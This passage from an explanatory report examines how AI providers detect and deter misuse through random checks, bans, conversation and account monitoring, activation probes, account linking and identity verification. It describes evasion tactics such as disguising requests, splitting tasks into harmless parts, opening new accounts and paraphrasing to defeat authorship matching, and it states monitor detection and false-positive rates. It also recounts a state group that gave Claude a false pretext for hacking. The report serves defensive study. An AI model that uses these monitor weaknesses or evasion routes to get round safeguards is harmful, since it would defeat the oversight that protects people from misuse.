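Batches therefore make more sense when each violation does little harm and the service wants to expose a whole network, such as a reseller's pool of accounts. Nobody appears to have published a test of batches on an AI service.

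A provider can also act once it has seen enough suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes this approach for businesses that build software on its models. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off the business's access for up to seven days while it reviews the case, and the business can appeal. If the business labels each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the person concerned, after warnings and a human review. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation.

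Some businesses have an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data. For these customers, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to review. As a result, an evader with such an agreement finds out sooner which request failed.

### Checking at random

A service that can't examine every conversation closely can still check some without warning. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the game that Hardt and colleagues described. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by what the person would lose if caught is at least as large as what they stand to gain.

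In the risk-score example, a user with a true score of 80 gives up 2 to disguise a request and gets an answer worth 3, for a gain of 1. If random checks catch one disguised request in ten, the user must lose 10 when caught to cancel that gain: the answer, worth 3, plus a penalty of 7. If checks catch one in three, losing the answer is enough. Closing an account is a penalty of 7 only if the user values the account that much, and a reseller with thousands of spare accounts loses far less.

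Checks also flag honest people, so more of them isn't always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, everyone is best off with just enough checking to make cheating not worthwhile. A company that isn't harmed by its own false accusations will prefer fewer checks and harsher penalties than would be best for society. This is a reason to be wary when a provider relies on permanent bans, since most of the harm from a mistaken ban falls on the user.

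These results are theoretical, and they assume that people know how likely a check is. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman studied what happens when people don't know, in a 1990 review of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in officers, penalties or threats of arrest. According to *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013), Sherman thought that offenders overestimate the risk when a crackdown begins and gradually learn that it is lower. Deterrence can therefore fade while the police are still there. But some can also remain after they leave, because offenders don't immediately realise that the risk has fallen.

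Sherman therefore advised police to keep crackdowns short and move them between places at random. *Using Crackdowns Constructively* similarly recommends repeated, unpredictable action with significant consequences for those caught. It cites random breath tests for drivers in New South Wales as a success.

Experiments give this idea mixed support. In Philadelphia in 2009, police patrolled 60 violent areas on foot for 12 or 22 weeks. Sorg and colleagues found that the effect wore off during the 22-week patrols but not during the 12-week ones, which fits Sherman's argument for short crackdowns. But once the patrols ended, none of the patrolled areas had less crime than the control areas. Since the patrols stayed in the same places for months, the experiment provides little evidence about unpredictable ones.

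Barnes, Williams and colleagues, including Sherman, tested unpredictability more directly in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*. Every day for 248 days, they randomly chose which of 15 high-crime areas would get a targeted patrol. The lasting effect was greatest when the police stayed away for four full days after a patrol.

An AI provider could similarly apply stricter checks to different accounts on different days. The deterrent effect would probably fade faster than on the street, though, because AI users can test a service so easily. Since any request that goes unchecked still gets an answer, random checks are a poor substitute for permanent safeguards against the most dangerous uses.

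### Investigating before a ban

Investigators who wait to ban an account may find others that belong to the same group. Anthropic had to decide how long to wait in mid-September 2025, when it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the timeline.

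| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before detection | The group told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms and was testing defences |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detected the operation and began to investigate |
| The next ten days | Anthropic worked out how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities |
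| November 2025 | Anthropic published its report |

The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks had succeeded. Anthropic normally investigates before it bans accounts, but here it banned them while it was still investigating. Each ban stopped one account but may have warned the group that the others were at risk.

The speed of the attacks was a strong reason not to wait. Claude did 80–90% of the detailed work. In one example, it took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent no more than ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. If Anthropic had left every account open for the full ten days, the group could have repeated these steps many times.

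Anthropic doesn't say how many of the break-ins happened after it detected the group, or whether the group returned under new accounts. The case therefore can't show how much harm the investigation allowed or how much the bans prevented. But it suggests that investigators have less time to watch a user when the model carries out attacks than when it only gives advice.

### Which users should get an explanation?

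The best evidence for explaining decisions comes from Reddit, where moderators often tell users why they removed a post. *Transparency in moderation really matters* summarises a 2019 study of 32 million posts by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert. They found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed, and that explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. The finding about bots is encouraging for AI services, which couldn't have a person explain every refusal.

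More recent research by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, covering about 10,000 Reddit users, supports the same conclusion. People broke fewer rules after their posts were removed, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines (reported in Alsup, 2026, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*).

Explanations may work partly because many users don't know what they did wrong. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 people a few hours after Reddit moderators removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand it. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

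On Reddit, other people can read the explanations too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that people who saw these explanations posted more afterwards. Other users can't see private chats, so a provider would have to publish examples of its decisions to get a similar effect.

Explanations seem less useful for serious violations. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from 2021 to 2025. Reasoned explanations were associated with fewer later violations when users had broken formatting rules, which are clear and easy to follow. When users had posted harmful or illegal content, longer explanations were associated with more violations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that moderators can stop such users from posting but can't easily persuade them to behave differently.

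Every user in that study received a message, so the study compares explanations with one another and doesn't show that silence would have worked better. Moderators may also have written more to the people they found most difficult. Reddit users who break the rules usually want to keep posting in the same community, whereas an AI user may only want one answer.

Secrecy also prevents users from appealing, and thousands of Anthropic's users have appealed successfully. Hardt and colleagues note that regulations sometimes require transparency. A law that required services to explain restrictions might, depending on its wording, prohibit silent ones but still let a service delay a ban or withhold details of its detector.

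The case for openness is strongest for curious users and people the service has wrongly refused. They may not know the rule, and most of them will follow it or appeal once they do. People in distress also need to know why a conversation has changed, because they might otherwise feel rejected.

The case for secrecy is strongest for organised groups, which can test a safeguard from many accounts and share what they learn. Determined individuals fall in between. They usually know the rule already, so naming it tells them little, but details of the detector could help them considerably.

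A service usually can't tell these people apart when it first refuses a request, so naming the rule and offering an appeal is a sensible default. A provider can reserve delayed action for accounts where it has other evidence of organised misuse, while continuing to refuse their most dangerous requests. An appeal also helps honest users who know the rule but still can't see what they did wrong, because a reviewer can look at what triggered the detector and correct the mistake without revealing the trigger.

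## How can monitoring follow a user who changes tactics?

Changing tactics helps a user only if it takes them out of the monitor's view. Rewording can get a request past a filter that judges one message at a time. Users can also start a new conversation to avoid a monitor that keeps no record of the last one, or open a new account to separate themselves from the old account's history. Providers can respond by monitoring whole conversations, everything an account does, groups of linked accounts, or activity that several companies have seen. Each wider form of monitoring catches some users whom a narrower one misses, but it also collects more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

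| What the provider watches | Change of tactics it can catch | Change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A request and its reply | Rewording, if the answer would still be harmful | Splitting the task into harmless parts |
| A conversation | Parts spread over several messages | Starting again in a new conversation |
| An account | Parts spread over days or weeks | Burying them among ordinary requests, or opening a new account |
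| Linked accounts | Ban evasion, or work divided between accounts | Accounts that share no signals, or that also carry strangers' requests |
| Several companies | Moving a task to a rival | Moving to an open-weight model |

### Judging a request together with its reply

An earlier Anthropic system checked prompts with one classifier and replies with another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a reply in disguised terms could look harmless to the second classifier, which had no access to the request. Their replacement judges each part of a reply together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

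Judging everything in context took about 50% more computing, so the researchers added a first check that needs less. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

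Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, much as switching to a weaker model does. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one kind of disguise and to 32% under another.

Context from a single exchange helps a monitor much less when the user splits a task into harmless parts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on disguised requests but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

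### Carrying a judgement through a conversation

Many filters judge the latest message on its own. *DeepContext* (2026) argues that this fails when harm builds up over several turns, and proposes a monitor with a memory of the conversation.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for hacking. Their monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. As Reflection AI's Beam model processes each word or part of a word, the probe compresses that activity, combines it with a running summary of the conversation, and produces a harm score from 0 to 1. If the score passes a threshold, the service can step in before the model finishes its answer. If the model refuses, the score should drop so that the user can carry on with something harmless. Because the running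 summary has a fixed size, the probe needs no more computation per word in a long conversation than in a short one.

The researchers trained the probe on more than a million passages, labelling each passage instead of whole conversations, which taught it where the harm occurred. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose language model reading the text. It flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions, which were hard cases, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The researchers left out passages that their AI judge couldn't label consistently, so the detection rate excludes some of the most ambiguous material.

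*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors flag harm at the right time. It simulated conversations in which a user split a harmful task into parts for an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with tools. A flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The table shows results for one monitoring model, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

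| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Every message, with the conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's actions, with the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Context helped the monitors recognise split tasks, but most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. The researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately, so a provider might not be able to get both results at once.

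They then changed some conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations. A provider may want to know about the request, but if it treats such a flag as a completed violation, it will penalise people who gave up when the model refused.

A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic bans. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 96 of them and flags 10% of the rest produces 9,990 false positives, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. The 0.56% rate that Alfano and colleagues found for coding sessions would still produce about 560. A flag from either monitor is better used to trigger a closer check.

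Longer conversations make monitoring harder. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on hacking requests, found that probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on sessions of up to about 221,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but its accuracy still declined as conversations grew longer.

Monitoring whole conversations matters for images too, because a series of individually harmless pictures can tell a hateful story. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports that a monitor with access to the whole session caught most such stories early, with very few false positives. Only the image service has that access, so a social network has to judge the finished pictures without the prompts.

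### Remembering what an account has asked before

Starting a new conversation clears a conversation monitor's memory, so the provider needs a record that stays with the account. The simplest way is to keep and check the user's most recent requests. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when many of those requests were harmful, but a user could push the suspicious requests out of the record by making enough ordinary ones.

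Their alternative scores every request and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, however old they are. Each time the user asks for something new, a language model examines the saved requests together and decides whether they suggest a harmful project. With a large model, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model they had trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

The tests used simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. Adding harmless requests still made the monitor much less reliable. This problem is hard to fix because every user with a long history has 30 requests that look more suspicious than the rest.

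A provider can also look for repeats of requests it has already refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls close similarity among refused prompts a strong sign of repeated attempts to get around a safeguard. Users whose requests were wrongly refused also rephrase them, so similarity is more useful for choosing which accounts to review than for deciding whom to punish.

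### Finding a tactic that nobody has described yet

All of these monitors need some idea of what harm looks like. Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", starts from what people are doing and groups similar conversations together. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the system's privacy, describes how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
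2. Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarises each cluster.
3. It removes clusters that contain few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model rates each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, to catch any personal details that remain.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad subject to a narrower one.

Clustering could reveal a new pretext spreading among many users, or thousands of accounts sending variations of one request, even if no analyst had anticipated the pattern. Removing small clusters protects the privacy of people such as a user with an unusual medical problem, but it also hides tactics used by only one person or a small group.

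Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that, even with these protections, personal details could slip through if several stages fail in the same way, and a summary could expose something sensitive about a community without naming anyone in it. Anthropic says it audits the protections regularly.

### Turning a few examples into a new safeguard

A provider that has found a new tactic can retrain a classifier to recognise it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They gave a language model one successful example of each of six known tactics and had it write about 1,000 variations per tactic, aimed at different harmful goals. They then trained a classifier on the variations and on ordinary requests, and set its threshold so that it wouldn't refuse more people than before.

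The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same tactics by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions it hadn't been trained on by a factor of more than 15. The second result is more relevant to users who learn, because they are unlikely to keep using a tactic that has stopped working. But the researchers had prepared the modifications in advance, and nobody was studying the new classifier for weaknesses.

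The method also assumes that someone notices the first successful attempts. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could identify harmful answers after the user had received them. But if a user gets parts that each look harmless and assembles them elsewhere, there may be no harmful answer to find.

Later work has proposed faster updates and used broader training data. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. The developer learns of new tactics from its own classifiers, the internet and people it pays to report them. Alfano and colleagues didn't wait for real users to supply all their training data. They generated much of it with a program that changed its approach when Beam refused. Detection kept improving as they added labelled passages,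 up to about a million. But real conversations were harder to judge than the generated ones, so a provider still needs examples from its own users.

Attackers can automate their side of the cycle too. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. That group was evading security software rather than an AI company's safeguards. Someone trying to evade a chatbot's safeguards has to test each new approach on the provider's own service, where every failed attempt can become training data. The provider loses this advantage if it doesn't recognise the attempts or takes too long to use them.

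### Linking a new account to an old one

When a user opens a new account, the old account's record is of little use unless the provider can link the two. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied 8,551 cases in which a banned Wikipedia editor returned under a new name. The old and new accounts tended to have similar usernames, edit similar pages and add similar text. A classifier that used such similarities could distinguish returning editors from harmless newcomers soon after they joined, with an AUC of 0.85. By the time moderators banned the second account, the researchers could nearly always rank the correct earlier account first.

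Before their first ban, users who later evaded it had typically been active for about 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for other banned users. A classifier could therefore predict which banned users would return, with an AUC of 0.78. A provider could use a similar prediction to decide which bans to follow up.

These results come from people whom Wikipedia caught twice. The data exclude editors who changed their habits enough to escape notice, as well as those who came back and behaved well. The missing group could be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit figures suggesting that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders.

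Chatbot users leave less writing to compare, since most prompts are short. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether 1,034 ChatGPT users could be recognised from their writing, using 20 prompts from each. The best system identified the writer of a single prompt 64.2% of the time when the writer was known to be among about 830 candidates. Rewriting the prompts with a paraphrasing tool reduced this to 42.9%.

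A provider has a harder task, because most new accounts don't belong to anyone it has banned. When the researchers allowed the system to wrongly match 1% of outsiders, it recognised only about 16% of known users. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 new accounts belong to banned users. The system would find about 160 of them and wrongly match 990 other accounts. Results could be better with real account records, because the study had only internet addresses to tell users apart, but they would have to be much better before writing style alone could justify a ban.

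Companies therefore combine several signals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how the company traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic compared internet addresses, technical details attached to requests and the infrastructure behind them. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. A typical prompt looked ordinary on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, revealed the campaigns.

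The companies made their accounts harder to link in ways that individuals could copy on a smaller scale. Moonshot used several types of account, so they looked less like one operation. A reseller with more than 20,000 accounts mixed such traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so linking everyone behind the reseller would have grouped strangers together. People in one household or office can also share an internet address. A single shared signal is therefore a reason to investigate, but a ban should require several that are unlikely to coincide by chance.

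### What companies tell one another

When a user moves a task to a rival service, each company has only part of the record. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Industry partners have also helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some campaigns, because they had seen the same people behave the same way on their own services.

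Companies can also learn from published reports, as OpenAI did when it linked the operator of A2Z to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. American companies report child sexual abuse material to one organization, NCMEC. For distillation, Anthropic mentions exchanging information directly with companies and authorities, but no shared body that collects, checks and passes on the information.

Technical indicators such as internet addresses and payment cards stop identifying a user who changes them, which may happen within a week. A description of how a group works should stay useful for longer, but another company has to translate it into something it can search for in its own records. The group can also read the description if it is public.

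Sharing also requires a suitable recipient. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation are AI developers with their own chatbots, and Anthropic can hardly rely on them to report their own accounts. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider to warn.

Companies that share information about users can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly links a user to a criminal group and others trust its judgement, that person could lose access to several services, and winning an appeal at one might not restore the rest. Companies could reduce this risk by treating a shared indicator as a reason to examine their own evidence, and by sending corrections to everyone who received the original report.

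### How much effort does evasion take?

Even an imperfect monitor can make misuse too much work to be worthwhile. Suppose one attempt in 50 succeeds and the provider bans an account after five attempts. A user then needs 50 attempts on average, or ten accounts, to succeed. If the provider bans an account after one attempt, the user needs 50 accounts.

What that means for the user depends on the price of an account:

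| Ban after | Accounts needed | If each takes two hours to get | If each takes three minutes to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attempts | 10 | 20 hours | 30 minutes |
| One attempt | 50 | 100 hours | 2.5 hours |

Strict bans lose most of their benefit when banned users can cheaply buy new accounts from resellers. Identity checks are meant to make those accounts more expensive.

Some users would also be luckier than the average. If 1,000 users each tried with a single account and gave up when they lost it, about 96 would succeed under the five-attempt rule and 20 under the stricter one. If one person could cause the harm alone, those 20 may matter more than the average.

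This calculation fails when users share what works. If someone posts wording that works half the time, about 97% of the people who copy it will succeed before their fifth failure. The provider can limit the damage by blocking the wording quickly, because anyone who arrives after that is back to one chance in 50. Users who learn from each refusal also improve their odds, and attempts that the provider fails to detect don't count towards a ban.

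The stricter rule looks much worse for legitimate users. Suppose a safeguard wrongly flags 0.05% of requests at random, the same share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged. Someone who makes 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of at least five. But real flags aren't random. A biologist or security researcher could collect five quickly, so even the milder rule needs a review before the ban.

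Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could replace these invented odds with measurements. Their paper sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer assembles harmful requests that represent a particular route to serious harm. Testers then try to get the system to answer them, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get each additional answer.

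The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend their time replacing accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team estimates how large the penalty should be by trying to regain access after a ban. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

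The model then asks how far this effort delays someone who is trying to cause harm:

**P_after(r/Q + E(r)) = P_before(r/Q)**

Here r is the number of harmful requests, Q is how many the person would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time they spend evading safeguards to get r answers. P is their chance of causing the harm after a given time, with or without safeguards. Someone who needs 100 answers and would make five requests a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 60 days, they reach the same chance of causing the harm after 80 days.

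Safeguards reduce risk in this model because some people give up. If 40 of 100 people would persist for 20 days but only five would persist for 80, 35 of those 40 give up before day 80. The developer estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage each success would do. It then subtracts the harm people would have caused without the AI model.

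Whether a repair keeps risk at an acceptable level depends on how soon it comes. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that defeats all the safeguards. Risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because people still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within a month would act soon enough. However, the three-month figure comes from example values, and a harm that requires only a few answers from the model would leave no such margin.

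The model covers novices who work alone with less than $30,000 and need at least two weeks. It treats their attempts as independent and assumes they would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. But attempts are not independent when people share a working method, and the requests change when a user sends the difficult ones to another AI model, as the relay platform's operator did. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

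The measured effort also depends on who does the testing. Alfano and colleagues gave two automated attackers the same 100 harmful goals, with Beam's safeguards unchanged. To achieve half of the goals, an older method needed 131 queries per goal, while their own needed 30. A developer that had used only the older method would have thought that defeating its safeguards took about four times as many queries as it did. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers well for successes, telling them as much about the safeguards as a real user could find out, and letting them continue for months after release.

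Recorded attacks are a weaker test because they can't adapt to a new monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam, made by an attacking program that had never received feedback from their probe. The probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77 without the probe. A persistent user needs only one attack that works, so the number of goals still within reach is more informative than the success rate per attempt.

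The same tests should include honest users who keep trying after a mistaken refusal. If they lose their accounts nearly as often as the testers do, the monitor is detecting persistence rather than misuse.

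## Should services verify who their users are?

Identity checks are meant to make a ban last. A banned user can often open another account within minutes. Account linking catches some of these people, but it relies on signals that users can change or that strangers may share. A legal identity is much harder to replace. Identity checks are contested because a service has to check many people who have done nothing wrong to recognise a few banned users.

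The service also has to verify users before it bans them. Otherwise, it has no name to compare with the passport someone shows when opening a new account. An identity check on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account would have exposed her only if OpenAI had already confirmed who owned the first.

### What a service can ask for

The simplest check is to require a phone number or a payment card. Neither proves much about who the user is, but both make it harder to open a new account, which may be enough to deter someone acting on impulse. They do little against organised groups such as resellers, which Anthropic says use fake or stolen cards.

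Government identification is a stronger check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says some users must show a passport, driving licence or national identity card to Persona, an outside verification company, and may also have to take a live selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the policy behind these checks was due to take effect on 8 July. An Anthropic spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of flagged accounts and gave their owners a way to appeal. The help page lists broader uses, including access to certain capabilities and "routine platform integrity checks".

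In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for businesses that build on its newest models. Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected developers to need photo identification from a permitted country and thought OpenAI might want to tie each developer to a single organisation. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that the checks verify the organisation and not its individual users, so a verified business can still have thousands of unknown users. Google lets administrators control which employees may use its Gemini app, but that is different from confirming who they are.

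Trusted access goes furthest, reserving risky capabilities for vetted users and giving everyone else a more restricted service. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved users can use Mythos.

| Programme | Start | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
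| OpenAI Daybreak | February 2026, as Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations doing authorised security work | Fewer refusals on security tasks; a higher tier adds specialised models |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | April 2026; worldwide since 11 September | Eligible organisations | A model built for life sciences research |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Already running by the end of August 2026 | People and organisations doing defensive security work | Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions; Mythos to follow |
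| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | First participants by the end of August 2026 | Life sciences professionals | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research |

At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, has been available to approved partners since 9 November.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme began with automated identity checks and later added tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. Individuals now also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get the key. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT with ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approved users still face some refusals.

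Organisations take on some of the monitoring. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant's research must fit its organisation's mission. The organisation must also name someone to oversee access, and it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

### What a conversation can't show

The strongest argument for trusted access comes from biology. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Most of their work passed a classifier that Anthropic had built to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The research involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. One researcher asked Claude to be vague in official progress reports about the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins.

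Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical work, and so can't allow the benefits while preventing the harm. The company called trusted user programmes "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities".

The cases support the claim that checking the content of requests isn't enough, but they don't show that verifying users' identities would be. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. Anthropic also mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher like that who applied for access could answer every question honestly and still be working on a weapon.

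A trusted access programme therefore has to judge institutions as well as people, which can exclude a lot of harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Trusted access could also help researchers whom safeguards wrongly block, including the biologists and chemists whom Anthropic has limited to its Opus models. It gives a vetted biologist a better option than rewording the same question. If enough legitimate researchers used it, a larger share of the requests still blocked would come from people with bad intent.

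The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits give more limited support for identity checks. The plaintiffs say the attacker's ban was easy to get around. Tying bans to verified identities would address that complaint, but not the charge that OpenAI should have warned someone. Moon reported that British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities. A confirmed name would help the police find the right person after a referral, but OpenAI would still have to decide to make one.

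### When the provider keeps no record

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. Because the provider can't look back at what these customers asked, it has to rely more on knowing who they are.

Anthropic restricted zero retention in June 2026, when it began keeping content from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. Its paper *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company needs this content to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. The relay platform for life scientists, for example, had used a zero-retention service to hide its users' requests.

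Many customers, especially in regulated industries, objected to Anthropic holding their data because they would have to notify their own clients and change contracts. Some also work under rules about who may read legal files or drug-safety reports.

OpenAI sided with the customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, where it promised to keep zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as taking opposite approaches.

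In OpenAI's system, content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn its type and severity but can't read the content. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting.

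Anthropic then announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, Anthropic's software analyses them, and the alerts go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for internal business. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period.

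Both designs let software connect suspicious requests over time without the provider's staff reading them. They differ in who can act on an alert. A bank will want to know that a thief is using its account, but a relay set up to serve blocked users has no reason to act on an alert about them. OpenAI receives a signal itself and can act without the customer's help, but it can't check the content to see whether the signal was wrong unless the customer shares it.

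Both arrangements still leave a record, since the customer now holds content that a court could demand or a hacker could steal. Both also work best when the provider has vetted the customer first.

### What identity checks cost users

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes, and an identity check can attach a legal name to those conversations. Anthropic says that Persona holds the identity images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. It also says its staff can view the images when necessary, such as during an appeal. This arrangement limits routine access but doesn't remove the risk of a breach or a legal demand.

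TechRadar reported that the checks worried some users. SC Media noted earlier criticism of how long Persona keeps data and of its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both companies.

Some people may stop asking sensitive questions if they have to give their names first. It is hard to measure how often this happens because services have no record of the questions people decide not to ask. The effect could be most harmful among the more than a million people a week who talk to ChatGPT about suicide, some of whom may have chosen a chatbot because they could stay anonymous.

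Identity checks also exclude people without the right documents. Anthropic requires a physical, unexpired government photo ID and rejects digital licences and temporary paper documents. A refugee with provisional papers or someone waiting for a replacement licence could fail. OpenAI's Daybreak isn't available in every region, and a security key and paid plan add expense for an independent researcher.

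A service that knows its users' nationalities can exclude them by nationality. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The government has since lifted the restrictions. Better identity records would have kept the models available to Americans but made it practical to shut out only foreigners.

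Even a successful identity check proves only who was present at the time. The owner can later rent out the account, or a criminal can steal it. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen from a hacked company. Stricter checks make verified accounts more valuable to thieves, so OpenAI has good reason to demand a physical key that thieves can't copy.

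People who refuse an identity check may also move to a service that doesn't require one, or to an open-weight model. They would include people worried about privacy as well as people planning harm.

These objections are much stronger against checking everyone than against trusted access. People shouldn't have to show a passport to get help with a letter, but it is reasonable to question a laboratory that asks for advanced help with viruses.

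### Why most flags could be wrong

A service could instead search for banned users who return and investigate only the accounts it flags. But these users, like harmful conversations, are so rare that most flags could be wrong.

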